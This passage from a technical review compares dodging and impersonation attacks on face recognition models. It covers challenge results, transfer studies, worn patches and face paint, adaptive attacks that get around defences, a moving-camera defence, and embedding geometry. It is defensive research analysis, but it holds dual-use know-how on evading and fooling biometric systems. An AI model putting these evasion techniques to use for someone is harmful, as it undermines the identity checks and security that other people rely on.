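These attacks only degrade the image, without steering the face towards any particular person, so they suit dodging but are useless for impersonation. Counting them would greatly inflate the difference in success rates between the two goals. Averaged over all four methods, dodging succeeded against the winner about 52% of the time, four times the average for impersonation. With only the two shared methods, the ratio is about two.

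The winner's EERs are much lower than the success rates suggest. Corrupted bits pushed about 82% of its genuine pairs below the threshold, but a lower threshold would have separated most of them from impostor pairs, with an error rate of 23% for each group. The embeddings therefore still held a good deal of information about identity. For Gradient Ascent the EER was about 50%, so the damaged photographs of a person resembled that person no more than a stranger would. Lowering the threshold to recover the winner's lost matches would also admit more impostors with undamaged photographs.

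The grid was the hardest attack to detect, although damage this visible should in principle be easier to catch than faint noise. Team-Roma's detector gave a grid-attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a clean one in only 77% of random comparisons, while the detectors from two other teams did so in over 93%. Overall, the best entry in the detection track, from a team at the University of Bologna and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, missed 0.19% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. A website that receives a damaged upload can ask for another photograph, which a street camera cannot do.

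### Ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same models

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation Feature Augmentation*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on models with and without a defence. They computed the attacks on ordinary models and tried them on FaceNet, MobileFace (a small network for phones) and two residual networks, IRSE50 and IR152, then on adversarially trained versions of these networks. The defence was Zhong and Deng's triplet penalty, which trains a model against impersonation but not dodging. Attacks had a budget of 10/255 and ran for up to 1,500 rounds.

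A complete comparison needs four success rates for each network, covering dodging and impersonation with and without the defence, all from the same attack, surrogate and photographs. The results on LFW with FaceNet as the surrogate come closest, but they lack one impersonation rate. Zhou, Ling and colleagues used a combination of four methods for dodging, but tried it for impersonation only on the ordinary models, not the defended ones. The last two columns below therefore use SSA, a single method that did almost as well as the combination on MobileFace and IRSE50.

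| Model attacked | Dodging, combination: ordinary | Dodging, combination: defended | Impersonation, combination: ordinary | Impersonation, SSA: ordinary | Impersonation, SSA: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% | 33.1% |
| MobileFace | 45.8% | 7.5% | 30.7% | 30.3% | 10.6% |
| IRSE50 | 29.2% | 12.2% | 47.9% | 43.3% | 16.2% |
| IR152 | 41.6% | 48.5% | 34.5% | 19.2% | 17.0% |

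The attacker had full access to the ordinary FaceNet, because it was also the surrogate. The defended FaceNet represents an operator who retrains the model after the attacker has prepared the pictures. Retraining stopped about two thirds of the impersonation attacks but only about a tenth of the dodging attacks. The difference between the attack methods is unlikely to explain this gap. On the ordinary networks, the combination's success rate was at most 1.8 times that of SSA, and 1.8 times 33.1% would be only about 60%.

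For MobileFace, by contrast, the defence cut dodging by 84% and impersonation by 65%, although training had included only impersonation. For IRSE50, the reductions were about equal, at 58% for dodging and 63% for impersonation. Training against impersonation can therefore also protect against dodging, and dodging doesn't always withstand a defence better than impersonation does.

IR152 is the strangest case because its defended version was easier to dodge than the undefended one. Ordinary recognition errors can't explain the increase, because Zhou, Ling and colleagues compare each altered picture with the original photograph, and the two would always match without the alteration. A higher similarity threshold might explain it, if the defended model places different people's embeddings close together, as RobFR's TRADES version of ArcFace did. The researchers don't report thresholds for individual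 models, so this is a guess.

The defence's effect also depends on the surrogate. Defending IR152 barely lowered the success rate of SSA impersonation attacks made on FaceNet, but it cut the rate from 59.1% to 23.3% for those made on IRSE50 and from 8.0% to 3.3% for those made on MobileFace. Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested dodging only with FaceNet as the surrogate, so dodging attacks made on the other two networks might also have failed more often against the defended IR152.

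They also set different thresholds for the two goals, with an FMR of 0.1% for impersonation and 1% for dodging. Each is the harder of the two settings for the attacker. At the 0.1% threshold, dodging would have succeeded at least as often as the table shows. For FaceNet and IR152, its lead over impersonation on a single defended system would therefore be at least as large. For MobileFace and IRSE50, where dodging has slightly lower success rates than impersonation, the order could change.

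Comparing each picture with its own original has a similar effect. The dodger starts at a similarity of exactly one, whereas two different photographs of a person are usually closer to the threshold. So dodging would probably succeed more often in ordinary use, with or without the defence.

The low rates for the defended models also depend on the attacks available at the time. When Zhou, Ling and colleagues added their own technique, BPFA, to the combination, dodging success rose from 12.2% to 24.7% on the defended IRSE50 and from 48.5% to 70.4% on the defended IR152. With SSA, BPFA raised impersonation success on the same two networks only to 21.3% and 21.6%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that transferred attacks could do better on the adversarially trained RobFR models than the attacks in their black-box setting. A low success rate for one kind of attack on such a model is therefore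 weak evidence about other kinds.

Taken together, two of the four networks support the idea that adversarial training blunts impersonation more than dodging, one contradicts it and one shows little difference. The FaceNet result is large enough to survive the mismatched methods. The others are less secure, and for IR152 the fall in impersonation from 19.2% to 17.0% is small enough to be chance with 1,000 pairs. (Two rows of the impersonation results for defended models are identical for LFW and a second collection, CelebA-HQ, which looks like a copying mistake, but neither row involves FaceNet as the surrogate or SSA.)

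### Pictures made for one goal and scored on the other

Using a single threshold for both goals would remove one of these problems. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, with an FMR of 0.1%, but they studied a different question, which was whether pictures made to impersonate someone also stopped matching the attacker. The figures below are for DI, one of the seven methods they tested, with MobileFace as the surrogate and LFW photographs. None of the models has a defence.

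| Model attacked | Matches the victim | No longer matches the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (full access) | 100% | 99.2% |
| FaceNet | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| IR152 | 18.4% | 2.2% |

Nearly every picture achieved both impersonation and dodging on the surrogate. On the two unseen networks, all seven methods impersonated more often than they dodged, and most pictures that matched the victim still matched their owner too.

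The attacks behind the low dodging rates in the last column weren't trying to dodge, so those rates don't show that transferred dodging rarely works. The two studies by Fengfan Zhou's group allow a rough comparison, because both used FaceNet as a surrogate, the same budget and the same MobileFace and IR152 models. Pictures made with BPFA for impersonation dodged IR152 in 4.7% of cases and MobileFace in 1.6%. When the group combined BPFA with other methods and aimed at dodging, the rates were 57.1% and 51.6%, even though a more lenient threshold made dodging harder. The extra methods and rounds would account for part of the gap, but probably not all of its roughly 50 points.

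An attacker can also attempt impersonation and dodging at once. By adding a dodging objective to DI and refining the result, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues raised the dodging rate from 18.2% to 36.4% on FaceNet and from 2.2% to 7.3% on IR152. Impersonation on the two networks stayed at about 26% on average. On IR152, however, dodging remained well below the rate that dodging-only attacks had achieved.

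They also tried these pictures on the defended FaceNet, MobileFace and IR152 models from the 2022 study, and their refinement again improved the results for both goals. These results can't complete the earlier table, because the surrogate was MobileFace instead of FaceNet and the tests didn't include an attack aimed only at dodging.

The same mismatch affects tests of privacy tools. Several of these tools edit a user's photograph to match another person, and their tests count that match as a success. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier tools of this kind give only weak protection when scored on dodging, and proposes editing the face for dodging from the start.

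## Tests in front of a camera: worn patches, adaptive attackers and a camera that moves

In most of the tests described so far, the attack reached the model as an image file. Someone who has to get past a real camera has less control. The camera may see a patch from the side, from far away or in poor light, and a printed patch can't change from one frame to the next. The camera can also take more than one picture, which helps the operator. One recent defence moves the camera to get a better view.

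### Designing a physical test

Wang and colleagues divide physical tests into two kinds. In a laboratory test, experimenters photograph people wearing the object under controlled conditions and pass the pictures to a face model. In an uncontrolled test, people try the object on a finished product, such as a phone, whose camera and software the experimenters can't adjust. Laboratory tests make it easier to find out why an attack worked. Uncontrolled tests are closer to real use, but a phone may refuse to unlock for reasons unrelated to the object.

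Either way, each person should wear the same object throughout, while the distance, angle and lighting vary. In *AdvScene*, a study of patches that fool image classifiers and object detectors, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that a test should map where one fixed patch works instead of reporting its success from one chosen view. They photographed patches in seven real scenes and compared the results with simulations. Pasting a flat patch into pictures gave success rates that were 93.5% consistent with the photographs, and reconstructing each scene in three dimensions raised this to 99.3%. The flat method was least accurate in close side views, where it could predict high success for a patch that almost never worked in reality. Yuan and Zhang didn't test faces, but their result fits Tong and colleagues' view that digital tests favour the attacker.

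The experimenter should fix the match threshold before seeing any attacked pictures, because a threshold chosen afterwards could make either attack look weak. The test also needs photographs of the same people without the object, to measure how often the system fails anyway, and with a plain version of it, to measure how many more failures come from covering part of the face. Only failures beyond the number in these two controls can be due to the pattern.

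Studies also count success in different ways. In an invented example, three people wear a patch in two videos of 100 frames each, and the system fails to match them in this many frames:

| Person | Indoor video | Outdoor video |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 10 |

Dodging succeeded in 480 of 600 frames (80%). The rate falls to 50% if a video counts as a success only when no frame matches, and to 33% if a person must also escape in both videos. It rises to 83% if a video counts as a success when most of its frames fail to match. The 600 frames come from only three people, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

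The choice affects the two attacks differently. If a system accepts a person as soon as one frame matches, a dodger has to succeed in every frame, while an impersonator needs only one success. A per-frame success rate would overstate the danger from dodging on that system and understate the danger from impersonation.

### Patterns that work from many views

A pattern computed for a single photograph often fails when the wearer turns their head. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation (EOT), scoring each candidate pattern by its average effect over many simulated changes, such as rotation, distance and brightness.

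If a person's similarity to their enrolled photograph is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.28, dodging requires a drop of more than 0.32. One pattern lowers the similarity by 0.60 from the front but by only 0.10 and 0.05 from two other angles, an average of 0.25. A second pattern lowers it by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 from the same angles, an average of 0.35. The second pattern dodges from two of the three angles and the first only from the front, even though the first produces the largest single drop.

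The average covers only the changes that the attacker simulated. Rotating a flat picture also isn't the same as walking around a head, which can hide part of the patch, and this difference matters when the camera moves.

### Three recent dodging trials

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 ran such tests. Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted patterns on people's faces. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) filmed people wearing a printed patch on the forehead. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had volunteers hold a phone near the mouth with a pattern on its screen. All three tested only dodging.

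| Attack | People | Recordings | Controls in front of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face paint | 20 | 1,120 photographs: five poses, two distances | Bare face and random pattern |
| Forehead patch | 10 | 60-second videos, indoors and outdoors | None reported |
| Phone screen | 5 | 125 trials per method | Blank and random screens, without figures |

The face-paint study has the best controls. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the thresholds using photographs of the unpainted participants from the same day, then tested ten ordinary face models. On average, the models recognised 99.5% of same-person pairs without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the most effective adversarial pattern. That pattern therefore dodged recognition about 20% of the time, and random paint accounts for roughly a quarter of those missed matches.

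The models behind this average differed widely. A FaceNet model recognised only 48.7% of the pairs with the most effective pattern, while an 18-layer residual network recognised 97.2%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a 50-layer network of the same family recognised only 80.1%.

The same pattern had a much larger effect in simulation. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues had used an image generator to paint it onto LFW photographs, average accuracy fell to 26.2%. Part of the difference comes from the easy conditions of the physical trial, in which every comparison used good photographs taken on the same day under the same lighting. With an old passport photograph, the similarity would start closer to the threshold, so a smaller drop would prevent a match. Several participants also reported anecdotally that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore the paint, but the study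 gives no counts.

The forehead patch had higher success rates, but success was defined differently. Kaznacheev and colleagues added ten reference pictures of each participant to a large face collection and counted the video frames in which the system identified the wearer as someone else. With LFW as the collection, ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 66% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 96%. With CelebA, the rates were 67% to 72% for ArcFace and over 99% for FaceNet.

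ArcFace still identified the wearer in about a third of the frames. A watchlist that needs only one good frame might have caught most of the wearers, unless those frames all came from a few people. The patch worked better on FaceNet, even though Kaznacheev and colleagues made it using ArcFace's similarity scores and not FaceNet's. In their digital tests on LFW, the adversarial patch fooled FaceNet 86.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a patch copied from another person's forehead and 15.9% for a plain grey rectangle. So changing the forehead can confuse FaceNet even without an adversarial pattern. Videos of the same people without a patch, and with a plain one, would show how much of the 92% to 99% is due to the pattern.

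Leonenkova and colleagues tested an unnamed commercial face-recognition camera. Each of the five volunteers tried five patterns per method, five times each. The two versions of the new method succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown on the same kind of screen. With only five people, the difference between 56% and 48% means little. The camera's reported confidence that a face was present was also higher with the new patterns than with the earlier ones. This helps to rule out a trivial form of dodging, in which the phone stops the camera from finding a face.

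None of these three trials tested a model known to have an adversarial defence. The commercial camera may have one, but Leonenkova and colleagues write that they did not test proprietary defences. The trials therefore show that dodging can work in front of a camera, but they do not show that it still works after adversarial training or any other defence covered here.

### What an adaptive attack has to include

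A physical attack can still be a weak test of a defence if the attacker ignored the defence when making the pattern. Two papers set the usual standard for avoiding this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences had seemed strong only because they gave the attacker misleading gradients or none at all (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them against attacks tailored to the defence (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

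An adaptive attacker has to optimise through the whole defence, including any step that cleans the picture before the face model receives it. Some of these steps have no useful gradient, such as a program that cuts out a suspected patch by making a yes-or-no decision about each pixel. The attacker can run the real step to get the output, then use a smooth substitute for it when computing the gradient. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a step is random, the attacker averages over many random draws, as EOT averages over views.

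The attacker should also try several objectives, because an attack on one weak component can succeed where an attack on the final answer fails because the path through the defence is long and complicated. An attacker who knows about the defence can always reuse a pattern made without that knowledge, so the best adaptive attack can't be worse than the ordinary one. If it appears to be worse, the search has probably failed, and the low success rate is weak evidence that the defence works.

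### A camera that chooses its next view

Embodied Active Defense (EAD) combines several views of a face, so a patch has to fool the system across all the views together. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* describes EAD and tests it against a newer version, REIN-EAD.

The loop starts with one picture. An ordinary ArcFace network turns it into an embedding, and the second network combines this with what it has kept from earlier views, then produces an updated embedding and a camera movement. The camera moves, takes another picture, and the process repeats. In symbols,

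$$(e_t,b_t)=F(o_t,b_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t)$$

$o_t$ is the picture at step $t$, $b_t$ is the stored information about all the views so far, $e_t$ is the combined embedding, and $a_t$ is the next movement. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that selects the movement. After the last view, the system compares the combined embedding with the enrolled one as usual.

EAD takes four views, and its policy favours whichever movement reduces uncertainty most at the next step. The researchers found that this often sent the camera back to places it had already been. REIN-EAD takes up to 16 views and learns its policy by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. With $L_t$ for the recognition error after step $t$, the reward for a movement is

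$$r_t=L_{t-1}-\gamma L_t$$

where $\gamma$, set at 0.95, gives later results slightly less weight. If the rewards are added up with that weighting over $H$ steps, everything between the first and last errors cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t=L_0-\gamma^H L_H$$

The policy can therefore move through a bad view to reach a good one. Suppose the error goes from 2.0 to 2.3 and then to 0.5. Ignoring $\gamma$, the rewards are −0.3 and 1.8, for a total of 1.5. A policy that maximized only the next reward might not have made the first movement.

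Before training REIN-EAD, the researchers computed adversarial patches against the ordinary face network and put patches on 40% of the training data. This takes less computation than DOA, which needs new patches throughout training. They also limited the camera's range so that it couldn't avoid the patch by moving to where it was out of sight. The limits appear to be about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down, if the published values are in radians.

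### Attacks made without regard to the defence

All the face tests were simulations. The researchers used an image generator to turn CelebA photographs into three-dimensional heads, added adversarial glasses covering 8% of the picture, and rendered the camera's view. They attacked 100 pairs of faces for each goal. Judging by the published percentages, they seem to have left out a few pairs, probably because the model had misjudged them before the attack.

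The table shows attack success rates for two of the white-box attacks. MIM optimises a pattern for one view, while 3DAdv uses EOT with 3D changes in viewpoint. Three of the defences clean the picture first. Local gradient smoothing weakens areas with sharp changes in brightness, PatchZero blanks out a suspected patch, and Segment and Complete (SAC) expands the suspected area to a larger square before removing it.

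| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | MIM: impersonation | MIM: dodging | 3DAdv: impersonation | 3DAdv: dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 89.0% | 98.0% |
| DOA | 79.6% | 95.5% | 75.3% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| Gradient smoothing | 83.5% | 5.1% | 49.5% | 30.6% | 77.9% |
| SAC | 86.8% | 6.1% | 73.5% | 64.6% | 78.6% |
| PatchZero | 87.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 4.1% | 0% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
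| REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 13.5% |

(The paper's appendix gives the undefended 3DAdv figures the other way round, with 98% for impersonation and 89% for dodging. Both attacks nearly always worked, so the mix-up changes little.)

SAC is an unusually clear example of a defence that works against impersonation but not dodging. Both MIM attacks always succeeded against the undefended model. With SAC, impersonation succeeded 6.1% of the time and dodging 73.5%. Removing the patch removes the features that imitate the victim, but it can also remove the wearer's own eyes and nose. PatchZero's results support this explanation. In these tests it used the same patch detector as SAC but didn't enlarge the area it removed, and MIM dodging succeeded only 6.9% of the time. A retrained SAC was better at finding patches, but MIM dodging succeeded against it even more often, 78.8% of the time.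 The researchers say it tended to cover more of the important parts of the face.

DOA's results go the other way for MIM, with dodging succeeding less often than impersonation. DOA might also have resisted better if it had been trained on stronger patches. The researchers report training it with ten rounds of search and a step of 2/255, so each pixel in a training patch could move at most 20 brightness levels from its starting colour. In the tests, MIM had 150 rounds with a step of 1.5/255, enough to move a pixel by up to 225 levels.

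For REIN-EAD, the difference between 7.4% and 13.5% is about six pairs and could be chance. When the glasses covered 12% of the picture, 3DAdv impersonation succeeded 15.8% of the time and dodging 34.0%, a gap too large to dismiss. Both rates are far below those on the undefended model, where the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time.

Taking more pictures doesn't stop every attack. When the researchers moved the camera at random and combined the views without a trained network, MIM impersonation succeeded 4.2% of the time, but 3DAdv succeeded 76.8% of the time. EOT with rotations of the flat picture reached 5.1%, so 3DAdv's higher success came from its three-dimensional changes. Adding the learned network for combining views cut 3DAdv's success to 30.8%, and EAD's learned camera movement cut it to 11.3%. The researchers report results for these partial versions only for impersonation,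 so the results don't show which part of the system protects against dodging.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

The main adaptive attack on EAD and REIN-EAD averages over camera movements chosen at random from the whole permitted range, without trying to predict the camera's actual path. The attacks on the cleaning defences use BPDA or similar substitutes. The last two columns below give the reported worst case for each defence.

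| Defence | Adaptive: impersonation | Adaptive: dodging | Worst case: impersonation | Worst case: dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DOA | 89.9% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradient smoothing | 38.4% | 78.9% | 48.8% | 78.9% |
| SAC | 48.0% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| PatchZero | 89.8% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| EAD | 8.3% | 22.1% | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| REIN-EAD | 4.2% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

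PatchZero's results show why adaptive tests are necessary. It stopped more than 90% of MIM attacks of both kinds, but an attacker who knew about the defence succeeded almost 90% of the time. DOA has no cleaning step to get around, so an ordinary white-box attack on it already accounts for the whole defence.

EAD performed much better, although the adaptive attack raised the success rate of dodging from 13.7% to 22.1%. Impersonation rose only from 7.2% to 8.3%. The gap between 8.3% and 22.1% is unlikely to be chance, so under this attack EAD protected less well against dodging than against impersonation.

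The REIN-EAD figures are harder to trust. An attacker who knows more about the defense should do at least as well, but all three adaptive attacks did worse than ordinary 3DAdv. The first succeeded 4.2% of the time at impersonation, against 7.4% for 3DAdv, and 8.2% at dodging, against 13.5%. The second attacked the stored information directly and the third tried to make the policy hold the camera still, and neither succeeded more than 3.1% of the time. The paper's worst-case figure for impersonation, 7.4%, matches the ordinary 3DAdv result, and its 14.4% for dodging doesn't appear among the detailed adaptive results.

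The most direct attack on REIN-EAD, which uses gradients computed through all 16 of its steps, is also untested because the computation needed too much memory. The researchers ran the same kind of attack on EAD, which has four steps, and it succeeded in 7.3% of impersonation and 15.8% of dodging attempts. They could easily have tried the patches made for EAD on REIN-EAD, but the paper reports no such test.

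EAD and the newer REIN-EAD have almost identical results against ordinary 3DAdv, so the extra views and new training made no clear difference there. REIN-EAD's advantage appears mainly in the adaptive tests, which are less complete for it than for EAD. A better attack might show whether REIN-EAD is actually stronger or only harder to attack using gradients.

### From rendered heads to real ones

The simulation also makes recognition harder in some ways and easier in others. The undefended ArcFace network was only 88.9% accurate on the rendered faces, far below what such networks achieve on LFW photographs. The average similarity between a rendered view and the person's original photograph was 0.58, so rendering had already changed the faces noticeably. Recognition is easier in that a rendered head stays still between views, and its glasses don't reflect light or slip down the nose.

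A real version would need a camera that moves around the face, or several fixed cameras. At a distance of half a metre, changing the viewing angle by 20 degrees means moving the camera about 17 centimetres. The computation takes 11.5 milliseconds per face on a graphics card, so most of the delay would probably come from moving the camera. Anyone trying to open a door, including an impersonator, has a reason to stand still for this. Someone dodging a street camera can keep walking or look away, and may be gone before the system has collected enough views.

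## Why dodging outlasts impersonation in some tests and not in others

EAD, the moving-camera defence, stopped most adaptive attacks, but those that still worked were more often dodging than impersonation. DOA, tested with the same adversarial glasses, let through fewer dodging attempts than impersonation attempts under one attack. Such results are easier to interpret if the claim that dodging is easier than impersonation is kept separate from the claim that defences reduce dodging less than impersonation.

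### Easier to begin with, or less reduced

The softmax models in RobFR show that a defence can do less against dodging, by one measure, even when dodging remains very slightly harder than impersonation. For the ordinary 50-layer version, Yang and colleagues report that dodging required a median change of 1.66 brightness steps and impersonation required 1.41. After PGD-AT, the figures were 10.34 and 10.23. The defence therefore multiplied the required change by 6.2 for dodging and by 7.3 for impersonation, but the increases in brightness steps were nearly equal, at 8.7 and 8.8.

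If dodging and impersonation both succeed every time on an undefended model, their success rates also can't show which attack succeeded by a wider margin. The attack with the wider margin may succeed more often once a defence is added.

The table compares eleven cases. "Full" knowledge means that the attacker can compute gradients through the defended model.

| Case | Threshold | Attacker's knowledge | Change | Easier with the defence | Reduced less by the defence |
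|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobFR, ArcFace with PGD-AT | Not stated | Full | Faint noise | Dodging, slightly | Dodging |
| RobFR, softmax with PGD-AT | Not stated | Full | Faint noise | Impersonation, barely | Depends on the measure |
| FaceNet with triplet penalty | FMR 1% for dodging, 0.1% for impersonation | Undefended version only | Faint noise | Dodging | Dodging |
| MobileFace with triplet penalty | As above | A different model | Faint noise | Impersonation, slightly | Impersonation |
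| IJCB, blurring or restoration | Not stated | A different model | Faint noise | Dodging | Unknown |
| IJCB, adversarial training | Not stated | A different model | Faint noise | Impersonation, slightly | Unknown |
| SAC patch removal | Same for both goals | Face model but not the removal step | Glasses | Dodging | Dodging |
| DOA, single-view attack | Same for both goals | Full | Glasses | Impersonation | Impersonation |
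| EAD moving camera | Same for both goals | Defence known, camera path unknown | Glasses | Dodging | Dodging |
| FACESEC, DOA | None (closed-set) | Full | Mask | Only dodging tested | Unknown |
| StyleAT | FMR 1% | Full | Edited face | Only dodging tested | Unknown |

I chose these cases for variety, so the number of rows with each result means little. No single column predicts the result. Faint noise, glasses and full knowledge each appear with both results.

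### How far each attack has to turn the embedding

Since embeddings have length one, the similarity between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, and an attack turns the embedding. Suppose a person's new photograph has a similarity of 0.7 to the enrolled one, an angle of about 45.6 degrees, and a stranger's has a similarity of 0, an angle of 90 degrees. A threshold of 0.3 lies at about 72.5 degrees, so a dodger has to turn the embedding about 27 degrees away from the enrolled one, while an impersonator has to turn it about 17.5 degrees towards the enrolled one.

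The two turns always add up to the same total, here about 44.4 degrees, so a stricter threshold increases the turn needed for impersonation and reduces the turn needed for dodging by the same amount.

| Similarity threshold | Turn needed for dodging | Turn needed for impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32.9° | 11.5° |
| 0.30 | 27.0° | 17.5° |
| 0.40 | 20.8° | 23.6° |
| 0.50 | 14.4° | 30.0° |
| 0.55 | 11.1° | 33.4° |

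Dodging and impersonation require equal turns of the embedding at a threshold of about 0.38. These angles don't translate directly into pixel changes, because a model may respond more strongly to changes in some directions than in others.

The 15 undefended RobFR models allow a rough check. On the ten with thresholds below 0.3, dodging needed about 1.3 to 1.7 times as large a change as impersonation. On four of the five with higher thresholds, the ratio was 1.2 or less. One of those four, FaceNet, with a threshold of 0.42, was the only model on which dodging was easier than impersonation. The fifth, trained with AM-Softmax, doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the highest threshold, 0.46, but a ratio of about 1.5. The comparison isn't controlled, since a model's threshold also reflects how widely it spreads faces.

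### Strict thresholds and a stronger impersonator

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, measured how strict thresholds affect impersonation. Their attacker can't see inside the target system but can submit pictures and read each one's score against the enrolled face. The attacker also has an open face model, and submits 100 faces whose embeddings in that model are almost perpendicular to one another. Each score shows roughly how far the enrolled embedding extends in the direction of the submitted face's embedding. The attacker combines the scores into an estimate of the whole enrolled embedding, and a second network turns that into a picture of a face.

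The test used LFW faces enrolled in Amazon's Rekognition service, which scores matches from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement. The improved attack corrects for differences between the two models and uses the directions in which real faces vary most. The full version also has a more accurate image generator.

| Attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
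|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, rerun | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| Improved estimate, old generator | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| Improved estimate, new generator | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

The strict setting almost eliminated the earlier attack but stopped only about 7% of the full new one. A strict threshold is most effective against attacks that barely succeed at a lenient one, and the earlier attack appears to be of this kind. In a test on an open model, it produced faces with an average similarity of 0.33 to their targets. Many of these would pass a threshold of 0.3, but only about 0.2% passed the model's threshold of 0.52, which Kim and colleagues estimated for an FMR of one in a million.

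Across the four open models in the study, the thresholds for that FMR were about 0.52 to 0.55. In the geometric example, a dodger would need a turn of only 11 to 13 degrees. The study tested only impersonation, so this figure is an inference. The study's success rates can't be compared directly with those for faint noise or glasses, because the attacker submits an entirely new picture with no limit on how much it differs from a real face.

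The strictness of the threshold doesn't explain every case. In the IJCB challenge, dodging did more damage than impersonation to the blurring and restoration systems even when measured by the equal error rate. The defended FaceNet is a clearer exception, because dodging survived the defence better than impersonation did even though the dodging test used the more lenient threshold, which makes dodging harder.

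### Poor aim and undirected damage

The geometry shows that whether dodging is easier than impersonation depends on how far the embedding turns. Dodging is commonly expected to be easier because a dodger can move an embedding in many directions, while an impersonator has to move it towards one person.

Let $\varphi$ be the size of the turn, and let $\rho$ measure the attacker's aim. An aim of 1 means that the embedding turns in exactly the best direction, and 0 means that it turns at a right angle to that direction. With the same starting similarities as before, the new similarity to the enrolled face is

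$$s_{\text{dodge}}=0.7\cos\varphi-0.714\,\rho\sin\varphi,\qquad s_{\text{imp}}=\rho\sin\varphi$$

The number 0.714 is the sine of the starting angle of 45.6 degrees. At a threshold of 0.3, the attacks need at least this much aim:

| Size of turn | Aim needed for dodging | Aim needed for impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 40° | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 50° | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 60° | 0.08 | 0.35 |
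| 70° | None | 0.32 |

When an attack turns the embedding by a small angle, impersonation tolerates more error in the direction of the turn than dodging does. Above about 43 degrees, dodging tolerates more error, and beyond about 65 degrees it can succeed with a turn in almost any direction.

Undirected damage to an embedding can cause dodging but is very unlikely to cause impersonation. In 512 dimensions, the similarity between a random vector and a chosen face has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. The similarity of 0.3 needed for a match is nearly seven standard deviations away, so a random vector has practically no chance of impersonating the chosen person. But if damage turns the embedding by 70 degrees in a random direction, its average similarity to its owner falls from 0.7 to 0.24, which is enough to dodge.

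Real faces don't behave exactly like random vectors. Kim and colleagues estimate that one impostor pair in a million reaches a similarity of at least 0.52. If the similarities followed a bell curve centred on zero, its standard deviation would be about 0.11, and still only about three strangers in a thousand would match a chosen person at a threshold of 0.3. Damaged pictures could also cluster in one part of the embedding space, which would make them match some people more often than others.

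This fits the black grids and corrupted pixels in the IJCB challenge, which worked well for dodging without moving a face's embedding towards any particular person's. It also fits many transferred attacks, because a direction computed on one model is only partly right for another. Yang and colleagues found that different face models rely on different parts of the same picture. Their transferred attacks on a Microsoft service succeeded 76.7% of the time for dodging and 65.0% for impersonation.

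The 2022 transfer tests by Fengfan Zhou's group seem to contradict this, because dodging succeeded less often than impersonation on the undefended IRSE50. But dodgers in that study started at a similarity of 1, so at a threshold of 0.3 the embedding would have to turn by 72.5 degrees instead of 27.

Poor aim may therefore explain why dodging often does better in transferred attacks, while impersonation usually needs a smaller change when the attacker has full access. The formulas follow from the geometry, but applying them to these cases is an inference. Success rates alone don't show how far an attack turned the embedding or how well it was aimed. A direct test would measure both on the defended model.

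### Hiding the evidence of identity

Covering part of a face can remove information that the system needs to recognise the person. The patch-removal tests come closest to measuring this effect separately. SAC and PatchZero resisted single-view impersonation about equally well, but SAC, which removed a larger area around the patch, let far more dodgers through.

The two defences differ in other details, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports the explanation better than the FACESEC mask results, in which the adversarial pattern accounted for most of the effect.

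In the IJCB challenge, corrupted pixels removed so much information, even without a patch, that no threshold would have let the restoration systems separate the damaged genuine pairs from pairs of different people.

This explanation doesn't help with RobFR, where each pixel changed by only a few brightness levels and the face remained fully visible.

### Genuine pairs that start closer to the threshold

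The RobFR results can't be due to training mainly against impersonation, because the attack used in training was untargeted. Such training might still make other defended models easier to dodge, but the triplet penalty results give reason to doubt it. With that penalty, MobileFace was trained only against impersonation, but dodging fell more than impersonation did.

A better explanation for the RobFR results is that adversarial training brought genuine pairs closer to the threshold. Yang and colleagues plot the distances of genuine and impostor pairs under normal and adversarial training but don't give their averages. The error rates from the later retest in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* allow a rough estimate if the similarities for each kind of pair follow a bell curve.

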